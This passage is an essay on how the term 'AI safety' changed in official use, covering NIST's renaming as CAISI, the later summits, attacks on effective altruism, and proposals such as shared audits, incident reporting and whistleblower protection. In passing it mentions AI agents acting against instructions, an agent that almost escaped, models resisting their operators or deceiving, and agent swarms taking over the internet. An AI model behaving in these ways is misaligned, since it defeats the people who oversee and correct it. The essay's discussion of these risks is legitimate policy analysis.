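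In March NIST sent new instructions to scientists who worked with the institute. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'* reports that NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. NIST also removed the task of developing tools to label synthetic content or trace where content came from. It instead asked for work on "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". Officials who wanted to get rid of "AI safety" evidently saw no reason to keep the terms used by its critics in AI ethics.

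The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes it as industry's main point of contact with the government for testing AI. Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He promised that standards would no longer limit innovators and that AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, found this somewhat contradictory and concluded that the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation.

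CAISI has continued much of its predecessor's practical work, including making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluating their models. Its tests focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". In July 2026 it and the British institute published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

But CAISI also took on duties that have little to do with preventing harm. It compares American systems with those of rival countries, looks for backdoors in foreign models, and represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. An agency that tests companies' products and also argues against foreign rules for them might find it awkward to report that a rule is needed.

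The table compares what each government named in its plans. "Not named" doesn't prove that nobody worked on a subject.

| Subject | UK plan, November 2023 | UK progress report, February 2024 | UK institute after the 2025 renaming | CAISI's duties, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named |
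| Manipulation of opinion | Yes | Effects on users in general | Yes | Only malign foreign influence |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Cybercrime only | Not named | Yes | Not named |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Not named | Expressly set aside | Not named |

Weapons and cyberattacks appear in all four columns. People can recognize both as large dangers without believing in superintelligence or caring about the distant future, and governments already had agencies responsible for them. These facts may explain better than any philosophy why official "AI safety" concentrated on weapons and cyberattacks.

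The federal government remained concerned about some kinds of bias. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop buying AI from companies whose chatbots show partisan bias. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the order counted ideas such as diversity, equity and inclusion as bias of this kind, and called DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI". A researcher who measures whether a chatbot gives worse career advice to women could once have expected support from the institute. Under the new rules, a company that corrected this problem might worry that officials would consider its chatbot biased for that reason.

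The last prominent use of "safety" in NIST's AI programme disappeared in 2026, when the AI Safety Institute Consortium became the AI Consortium. NIST set up the consortium in 2023 and says more than 280 organisations took part. The National (2026) reports that the renamed consortium will concentrate on innovation and adoption, with six groups working on ways to measure and evaluate AI.

### The later summits

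The summits moved away from the word "safety" at about the same time. In May 2024 governments meeting in Seoul agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. France hosted the next summit, in February 2025, and called it the AI Action Summit. The US vice president, JD Vance, told delegates there that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and argued for less regulation. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration, which called for responsible AI development. Britain renamed its institute days later, and *Fortune* treated the two events as part of a trend towards putting innovation first.

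India's AI Impact Summit followed in February 2026, the first of the series in a developing country. "Impact" could cover harms to workers as easily as benefits to business, so the summits' titles alone show little about what delegates discussed. But they show that, little more than two years after Bletchley, a government no longer needed to put "safety" in the name of a large AI meeting.

The network of institutes also changed its name, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members still test models together. In a joint exercise in July 2025, several countries examined whether AI agents leak sensitive information or help with fraud, which are more everyday concerns than those of the Bletchley summit. Some governments still use the word "safety". Australia has an AI Safety Institute, which signed a cooperation agreement with Britain's institute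 in May 2026, and a month later Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on advanced AI "safety and security".

### Washington turns on effective altruism

Until 2026 the Trump administration's complaints about "AI safety" mostly concerned regulation and diversity policies. After Jacob Coxon's resignation that September, its allies also began to attack effective altruism, the movement behind some of the field's funding. In an essay summarised by Free Press Journal, Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies, argued that effective altruism was the ideological force behind the AI safety movement and that effective altruists were trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans. As a warning he cited Sam Bankman-Fried, who spoke of giving away his fortune to protect humanity before a court convicted him of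 stealing billions from customers.

Trump went further and dismissed the danger itself. Speaking to a technology conference in Los Angeles through the phone of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, he said robots would not take over and called the whole thing a hoax. On his social network he compared fears of AI "destroying Humanity" to claims of Russian interference in elections, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong president. He added that his administration had already stopped AI "people" from doing "bad" things, but didn't explain what he meant.

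Some effective altruists felt that officials were singling them out. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, cites a post that month from a Department of War account as an example. Olvera, a former diplomat who works on AI policy, replies that people who expect AI to kill everyone are a loud minority even within AI safety. She says most people she knows in the field work on subjects such as computer chips, cybersecurity and export controls. Many, she says, joined because they cared about AI and had no prior interest in effective altruism, and some would rather not use the label "AI safety". This is one insider's impression, but it fits the evidence that people in the field have more than one motive.

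AI ethics researchers would recognize Sankar's premise. In 2023, Chen had described the existential-risk camp as a well-funded, well-connected group that increasingly set the terms of debate and included "true believers in effective altruism". Gebru and Torres had made similar claims. They all think a small movement has too much influence over what "AI safety" means, and suspect that its members' concern for humanity hides a wish for power.

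Chen and Sankar reach nearly opposite conclusions. Chen wants to challenge surveillance and the decline of workers' power, which would mean more limits on companies that build and sell AI. The signatories of the 2023 letter objected to biometric surveillance and predictive policing, so they would probably want closer control of firms like Palantir. Sankar treats effective altruism as the threat to ordinary people and sees much less to fear from the industry. Someone could accept everything he says about the movement and still think governments should regulate Palantir more strictly.

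The shared premise isn't enough to choose between these policies. Ignoring the movement's warnings makes sense only if they are false. The case for regulating present harms depends on those harms being serious and on companies failing to prevent them on their own.

AI ethics researchers' arguments may also help people who oppose everything else the researchers want. An official can quote them on longtermists' influence and ignore what they say about wage theft. There is no good evidence that Sankar or the administration took the idea from them, and people who disliked Bankman-Fried could easily have become suspicious of his friends without reading an academic paper. But NIST's instructions of March 2025 show what can happen when officials hostile to regulation decide which words to delete.

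### The White House accord

In September 2026 President Trump, who had called the dangers of AI a hoax, signed an agreement on the technology with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press (September 2026) reported on the agreement, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" dated 29 September, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump described it as "morally binding".

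The accord deals with how companies supervise themselves, so its effect on either kind of harm depends on what the auditors examine. An auditor could look for signs that a model resists its operators and ignore discrimination, or do the reverse. Stosz's worry about companies that choose their own evaluators also applies here. The administration had removed "safety" from the names of its institute and its consortium, but it chose "super intelligence" for the name of the accord. That term points more directly than "safety" to the prospect that frightens Yudkowsky.

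### Did present harms gain anything?

Events in Britain after the government stopped using the word "safety" seem to only partly support the view that the word had been drawing official attention towards extinction and away from present harms. Britain set up a new research team to work on fraud and child sexual abuse, at a time when, according to Kyle, reports of AI-made abuse images had quadrupled in a year. But the institute dropped discrimination from its plans, and Kyle's letter doesn't describe any new money or staff for it elsewhere.

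The case is clearer in the United States, where NIST removed fairness and the labelling of synthetic content from its instructions in the same revision that removed "AI safety". People whom a hiring algorithm rejects unfairly, or whose faces appear in fake sexual images, had less reason to expect help from the body after it was renamed. Other agencies and state governments may have done more for these people since, but not because of the new name.

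Neither country's experience shows clearly how much the word "safety" itself mattered. Voters had changed both governments since Bletchley, and the new governments would probably have changed the institutes' priorities whatever the institutes were called. The American administration opposed diversity policies in every field, including many where extinction risk was not an issue. British ministers wanted economic growth, and announced a partnership with Anthropic in the same press release as the renaming.

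Still, the changes are evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim, which holds that officials would give more attention to bias and workers' rights if they gave less to extinction. When the American government lost interest in extinction, it lost interest in those subjects too. In Britain, research on loss of control continued after ministers had set bias aside, so a critic could argue that concern about loss of control did displace concern about bias. Testing that argument would require the institute's budget by topic before and after February 2025, including any spending on discrimination in its first year.

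## Should the term be widened, narrowed or replaced?

Hardly anyone is happy with how people now use "AI safety". The three main proposals are to let the term cover every harm from AI, to give each kind of danger its own name, and to stop arguing about the words and look for measures that people can support for different reasons.

### One term for every harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a broad term on philosophical grounds. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, the philosopher who co-wrote the review of 383 safety papers, made a more practical argument in Tech Policy Press in 2025. She said a broad term would let legislators write rules about failures they can observe, without first deciding whether superintelligence is possible. People can agree that financial models should resist manipulation and that self-driving cars should obey speed limits, even if they never agree on the probability of extinction.

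Kasirzadeh answers the objection that repairs to today's systems won't work on a superintelligence. She says safety engineering has always been incremental, and that early aircraft inspections grew into today's strict rules through decades of learning from failures. Her reply is a good reason to study smaller accidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face. But someone has to survive a failure to learn from it, so her reply is less likely to persuade people who expect the first very large failure to kill everyone.

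She also considers the view that talk of extinction is useful because it focuses attention and funding. She accepts that focus has value, but thinks it does damage when it crowds out other research or erodes public trust. She believes visible short-term results could help sustain spending on long-term risks.

The main drawback of a broad term is that it doesn't rank the harms it covers. A legislator may be able to avoid estimating the chance of a disaster, but a foundation has to estimate it when choosing between an audit of police software and a study of deception in future models.

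### A name for each concern

Anthony Aguirre advised people to name each concern exactly. Critch and Krueger's "existential safety" does the same for the largest danger.

The best argument for separate names is that they make it harder for people to take credit for work they aren't doing. In an online discussion among effective altruists, one participant imagined three reasons a researcher might try to stop a model from saying sexist things. The researcher might want practice at controlling more dangerous systems, might think sexism matters in itself, or might find "AI safety" too hard and turn to a problem that looks solvable while still calling the work "safety". A company could employ many researchers with the third motive and boast of a large safety team, though none of them worked on loss of control.

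Another participant replied that a researcher who finds the case for extinction risk flimsy is still literally making AI safer, and shouldn't be accused of "safewashing" for saying so. But this participant liked the phrase "existential safety" because it would clear up much of the confusion.

Separate names also have a drawback, because harms can cross categories. Kasirzadeh (2024) describes a "risk fragmentation problem" in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, in which separate frameworks for social, catastrophic and existential risks leave gaps where dangers can build up unnoticed. For example, one regulator might watch for fraud and another for cyberattacks, while neither considers how customers who already distrust their bank would react to an attack on it.

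New names can also drift in meaning, as "alignment" has. A new name may not change the work much either. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and went on studying loss of control.

### An agreement that leaves out the reasons

In 2021 the policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested that people worried about near-term and long-term problems could work together without settling their differences. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, where people commit to a particular action without agreeing on why it is right. Stix and Maas think this makes sense when the underlying disagreement is unlikely to be resolved soon and some shared practical problem is urgent. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an achievement that such agreements made possible.

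One of their examples is the publication of AI research. Some people fear that criminals will misuse a new language model, and others fear the open development of far more advanced systems later. Both groups could support a norm that researchers consider possible misuse before they publish.

Stix and Maas argue that a divided field loses influence. In 2003, a public quarrel between two nanotechnology researchers, Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, left people with a caricature of the field. By contrast, the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems agreed on concrete policy goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty. These cases make it plausible that unity works, but a few chosen examples can't show that it usually does.

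Cooperation could also help both groups pass legislation. A participant in another online discussion imagined a council in which 30% of members worry about present harms and 30% about existential risk. Neither group can pass anything alone, but together they have 60% of the votes, enough to pass a joint bill. They would lose their majority if a sixth of each group refused to vote for the other group's half of the bill, since that would leave them with only 50%.

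They also face organised opponents. NPR reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, founded Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against candidates who favour regulation. The fund has reported raising more than $75 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026).

Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements are stopgaps and can break when circumstances change. Their most useful warning is that a vague agreement, such as that companies should "develop AI responsibly", only hides disagreement, whereas a certification scheme with named tests commits people to something. The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* describes populists on the left and right who agree on little except that someone should rein in AI, which is a vague agreement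 until they say how.

A more concrete attempt is Kapoor (2025), *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*. "AI 2027" is a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which AI soon far surpasses people. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, takes the rival view and compares AI with electricity and the internet. Both sides support measures that include independent audits, transparency from developers, better government tracking of AI, and keeping AI from controlling critical systems by itself. The list is impressively specific given how much the forecasts differ. But both forecasts are about how capable AI will become, so the list doesn't show that campaigners on policing or workers' rights would sign it.

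### Three measures as a test

Incident reporting, independent audits and whistleblower protection look like good candidates for a wider agreement. The table lists the likely gains and disputes, inferred from what each camp says it wants.

| Measure | Gain for people who fear extinction | Gain for people concerned with present harms | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Early warning of agents that act against instructions | A record of harms that companies can't dismiss as anecdotes | What counts as an incident, and who may read the reports |
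| Independent audits | Outside tests for deception and loss of control | Outside tests for discrimination and privacy loss | Which systems and harms the auditor examines |
| Whistleblower protection | Warnings from inside the companies with the most capable models | Warnings about harmful products and suppressed research | How serious a danger must be |

Kasirzadeh recommends reporting AI incidents to a confidential database of near misses, like aviation's, with shared categories for the causes. Confidentiality encourages companies to admit embarrassing failures, which helps researchers who want to learn from an agent that almost escaped. It does little for someone who has lost benefits because of a faulty program and needs to know about the fault to appeal. The two camps could probably agree to keep near misses confidential and publish cases in which someone was harmed.

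Kasirzadeh also proposes "safety science courts", in which experts from several fields would audit models, try to replicate companies' claims and publish advice, much as drug-safety committees do. Each camp could bring its own tests to the same auditors. But audits limited to the most advanced models would miss systems such as a lender's credit-scoring software. Kasirzadeh's proposed baseline rules would cover both "safety-critical" and "rights-critical" settings, and a law on audits would need a similar scope to keep both camps' support.

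Both camps know people who took risks to speak up, such as Timnit Gebru at Google and Kokotajlo at OpenAI. A badly drafted law could protect only one of them. If it covered only warnings about disasters large enough to meet the threshold in the draft bill that Anthropic backed, Kokotajlo's warnings would qualify, but Gebru's paper on the problems of large language models probably wouldn't.

Whistleblower protection might also appeal to people who fear extinction but disagree about what to do. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, discusses one such disagreement in *Contra Scott on SURA* (November 2026). Scott Alexander opposes SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), the idea that people who think their AI company is endangering the world should resign and tell the public why. He wants to keep open a "plan C", in which the more careful companies build very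 powerful AI first, use their lead to make it safer, and release it as late as they can. Buterin objects that this amounts to much the same as the nationalist plan to win the race. They don't need to settle this to support a whistleblower law, since an employee who stays to make AI safer needs protection at least as much as one who resigns.

### Where agreement breaks down

Reports, audits and whistleblowers produce information that is useful whichever camp is right about the danger, but the value of a rule that stops companies from building or releasing models depends on which camp is right.

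A pause in AI development makes most sense to people who think the next few models could be disastrous. It does little for someone worried about hiring software already on sale, unless regulators use the time to catch up. Even people who take the danger seriously disagree about a pause. Alexander's plan C depends on the careful companies continuing to move fast. The New York Times places Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind "in the middle" because he supported Dario Amodei's call to slow down but said the details still needed work.

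Restrictions on open models, which anyone can download and run, cause a different split. Naam (2026) argues in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* that concentration of power is the greatest risk, and that broad access gives defenders the tools to secure their own systems. Many people in AI safety would prefer fewer models under tight control. AI ethics researchers could take either side, because they object both to the concentration of power in a few companies and to the abusive images people make with open tools.

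Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, says his preference for many models would weaken if he believed that a single model could pose a material risk of extinction. Stix and Maas's method can't help much here because it sets aside the disagreement about extinction, and Naam's choice of policy depends on that disagreement.

A bargain in Congress could divide the camps more quickly than either of these. Leicht describes the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte presented in 2026. It would turn the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into federal law and strengthen CAISI, the government's testing centre. In exchange, it would override many state AI laws, as the industry has long wanted. Someone who mainly fears loss of control might accept that trade, but someone who relies on a state law against biased hiring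 software would want to know whether the act would override it.

### Can small harms add up to an existential risk?

Kasirzadeh tries to bring the camps together in another way, by arguing that the dangers they worry about are connected. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that his concerns were different from Gebru's, which he didn't consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh thinks this assumes that an existential catastrophe must be a single, sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. She calls that a *decisive* risk, and contrasts it with an *accumulative* one, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

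She illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have made sensible public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and constant surveillance has led people to censor themselves. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, and governments busy with their own crises can't coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

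None of the earlier harms would have destroyed civilisation, but each made recovery less likely. Suppose a healthy society would fail to recover from one in 1,000 such cyberattacks, and a weakened one from one in 100. The same attack is then ten times as likely to end in permanent collapse, even though the attackers are no more capable.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can travel, but most economies recovered, so it is poor evidence that a worse shock would be irreversible. She also considers the complaint that nobody could track so many interacting harms, and replies that the complexity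 is a reason to build better monitoring and to test the idea in simulations. Until somebody does this, the case for accumulative risk is as much an inference as the case for a takeover.

Her idea would affect policy as well as what present harms are called. She would deal with decisive risks through central control of advanced AI, somewhat as governments try to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. For accumulative risks, she wants a network of regulators, each watching one sector and sharing data with the others. A few of the safety researchers interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* were already thinking along similar lines, and worried about extreme inequality and the collapse of human institutions.

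But accumulative risk connects only some of the two camps' concerns. Kasirzadeh herself says that not all social risks have existential implications. In her scenario, the attack on the power grids would already count as a catastrophic risk, and removing discriminatory profiling would not obviously prevent the collapse. A wrongful arrest may slightly weaken trust in the police, but that isn't why it is wrong. If present harms mattered only as steps towards collapse, Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit would rank very low. Accumulative risk therefore gives people who fear extinction a new reason to care about some present harms. AI ethics researchers already had other reasons to care about those harms, and may not want to replace them with this one.

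### Is extinction the wrong message?

Narayanan and Kapoor use Kasirzadeh's idea without the existential part. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology in October 2026, they give the example of chatbots that send far fewer readers to news sites than search engines do. This speeds up the decline of journalism, and the wider effects may not show for a long time. People get used to such decay because it is gradual.

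Narayanan and Kapoor think warnings of extinction are sincere but mistaken, and "counterproductive to AI safety". In their essay, they reject both popular stories about these warnings, that the danger is real and imminent or that the people who warn of it are lying.

They nevertheless agree with effective altruists that governments spend far too little on preventing rare disasters, and they suspect that voters reward politicians for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one. Since the 2009 swine flu outbreak, at least 11 high-level panels have recommended ways to prepare for pandemics, but governments never carried out most of the recommendations. A 2019 report put the cost of adequate preparation at only $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries.

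They think cybersecurity is in a worse state because its experts don't routinely model catastrophes. The insurance market Lloyd's does not cover severe state-backed cyberattacks, since the losses could exceed what insurers can bear. Five years ago, Narayanan was telling his students that a chain of failures could take down essentially the whole internet for a long time. So the essay doesn't dismiss Amodei's warning that swarms of agents might take over the internet, though it finds the wording somewhat exaggerated.

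Narayanan and Kapoor object to calling such dangers "AI safety" problems and trying to solve them with methods such as alignment. They think AI amplifies existing risks. A stock of vaccines, for instance, is useful whether or not a terrorist used a chatbot to design the virus. Their argument is about funding as well as the label, because it would leave much of the work to public health and security experts who may never use the term.

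The claim that the warnings are counterproductive is harder to support. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a March 2026 trial by the research group Social Change Lab. The trial measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different harms from AI. Extinction came last, with a score of 14 out of 100. A month earlier, PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, had drawn only about 300 people to its biggest protest.

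But a message can fail to mobilise people without doing harm. NPR reports that Jacob Coxon's accusations prompted Amodei and other chief executives to call for a slowdown. Quieter methods have worked too. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits lobbying by insiders with President Biden's executive order and with the success of Britain's institute in recruiting technical staff. To show that warnings of extinction are counterproductive, Narayanan and Kapoor would need cases in which the warnings reduced support for a useful measure.

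The more basic reply from people who consider extinction the largest danger is that, if the danger is real, a movement that plays it down to attract supporters leaves out its most important message. AI Futures Project, answering Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay, disputes that anyone can separate out a category of "speculative risk" and give it lower priority.

Transformer reports that people in the AI safety community have long worried that everyday concerns would displace existential risk and might push it out of legislation altogether. The British trial makes this worry more reasonable, because a coalition seeking votes will lead with the messages that work and may be quick to give up the one that works worst in negotiation. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First thinks everyday concerns will instead bring people in, since someone angry about losing a job may also believe that AI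 could escape human control.

The Great American AI Act is some evidence for McCoy's side. Its drafters kept the rules for frontier AI and offered to give up state laws, so negotiators don't always drop existential risk first.
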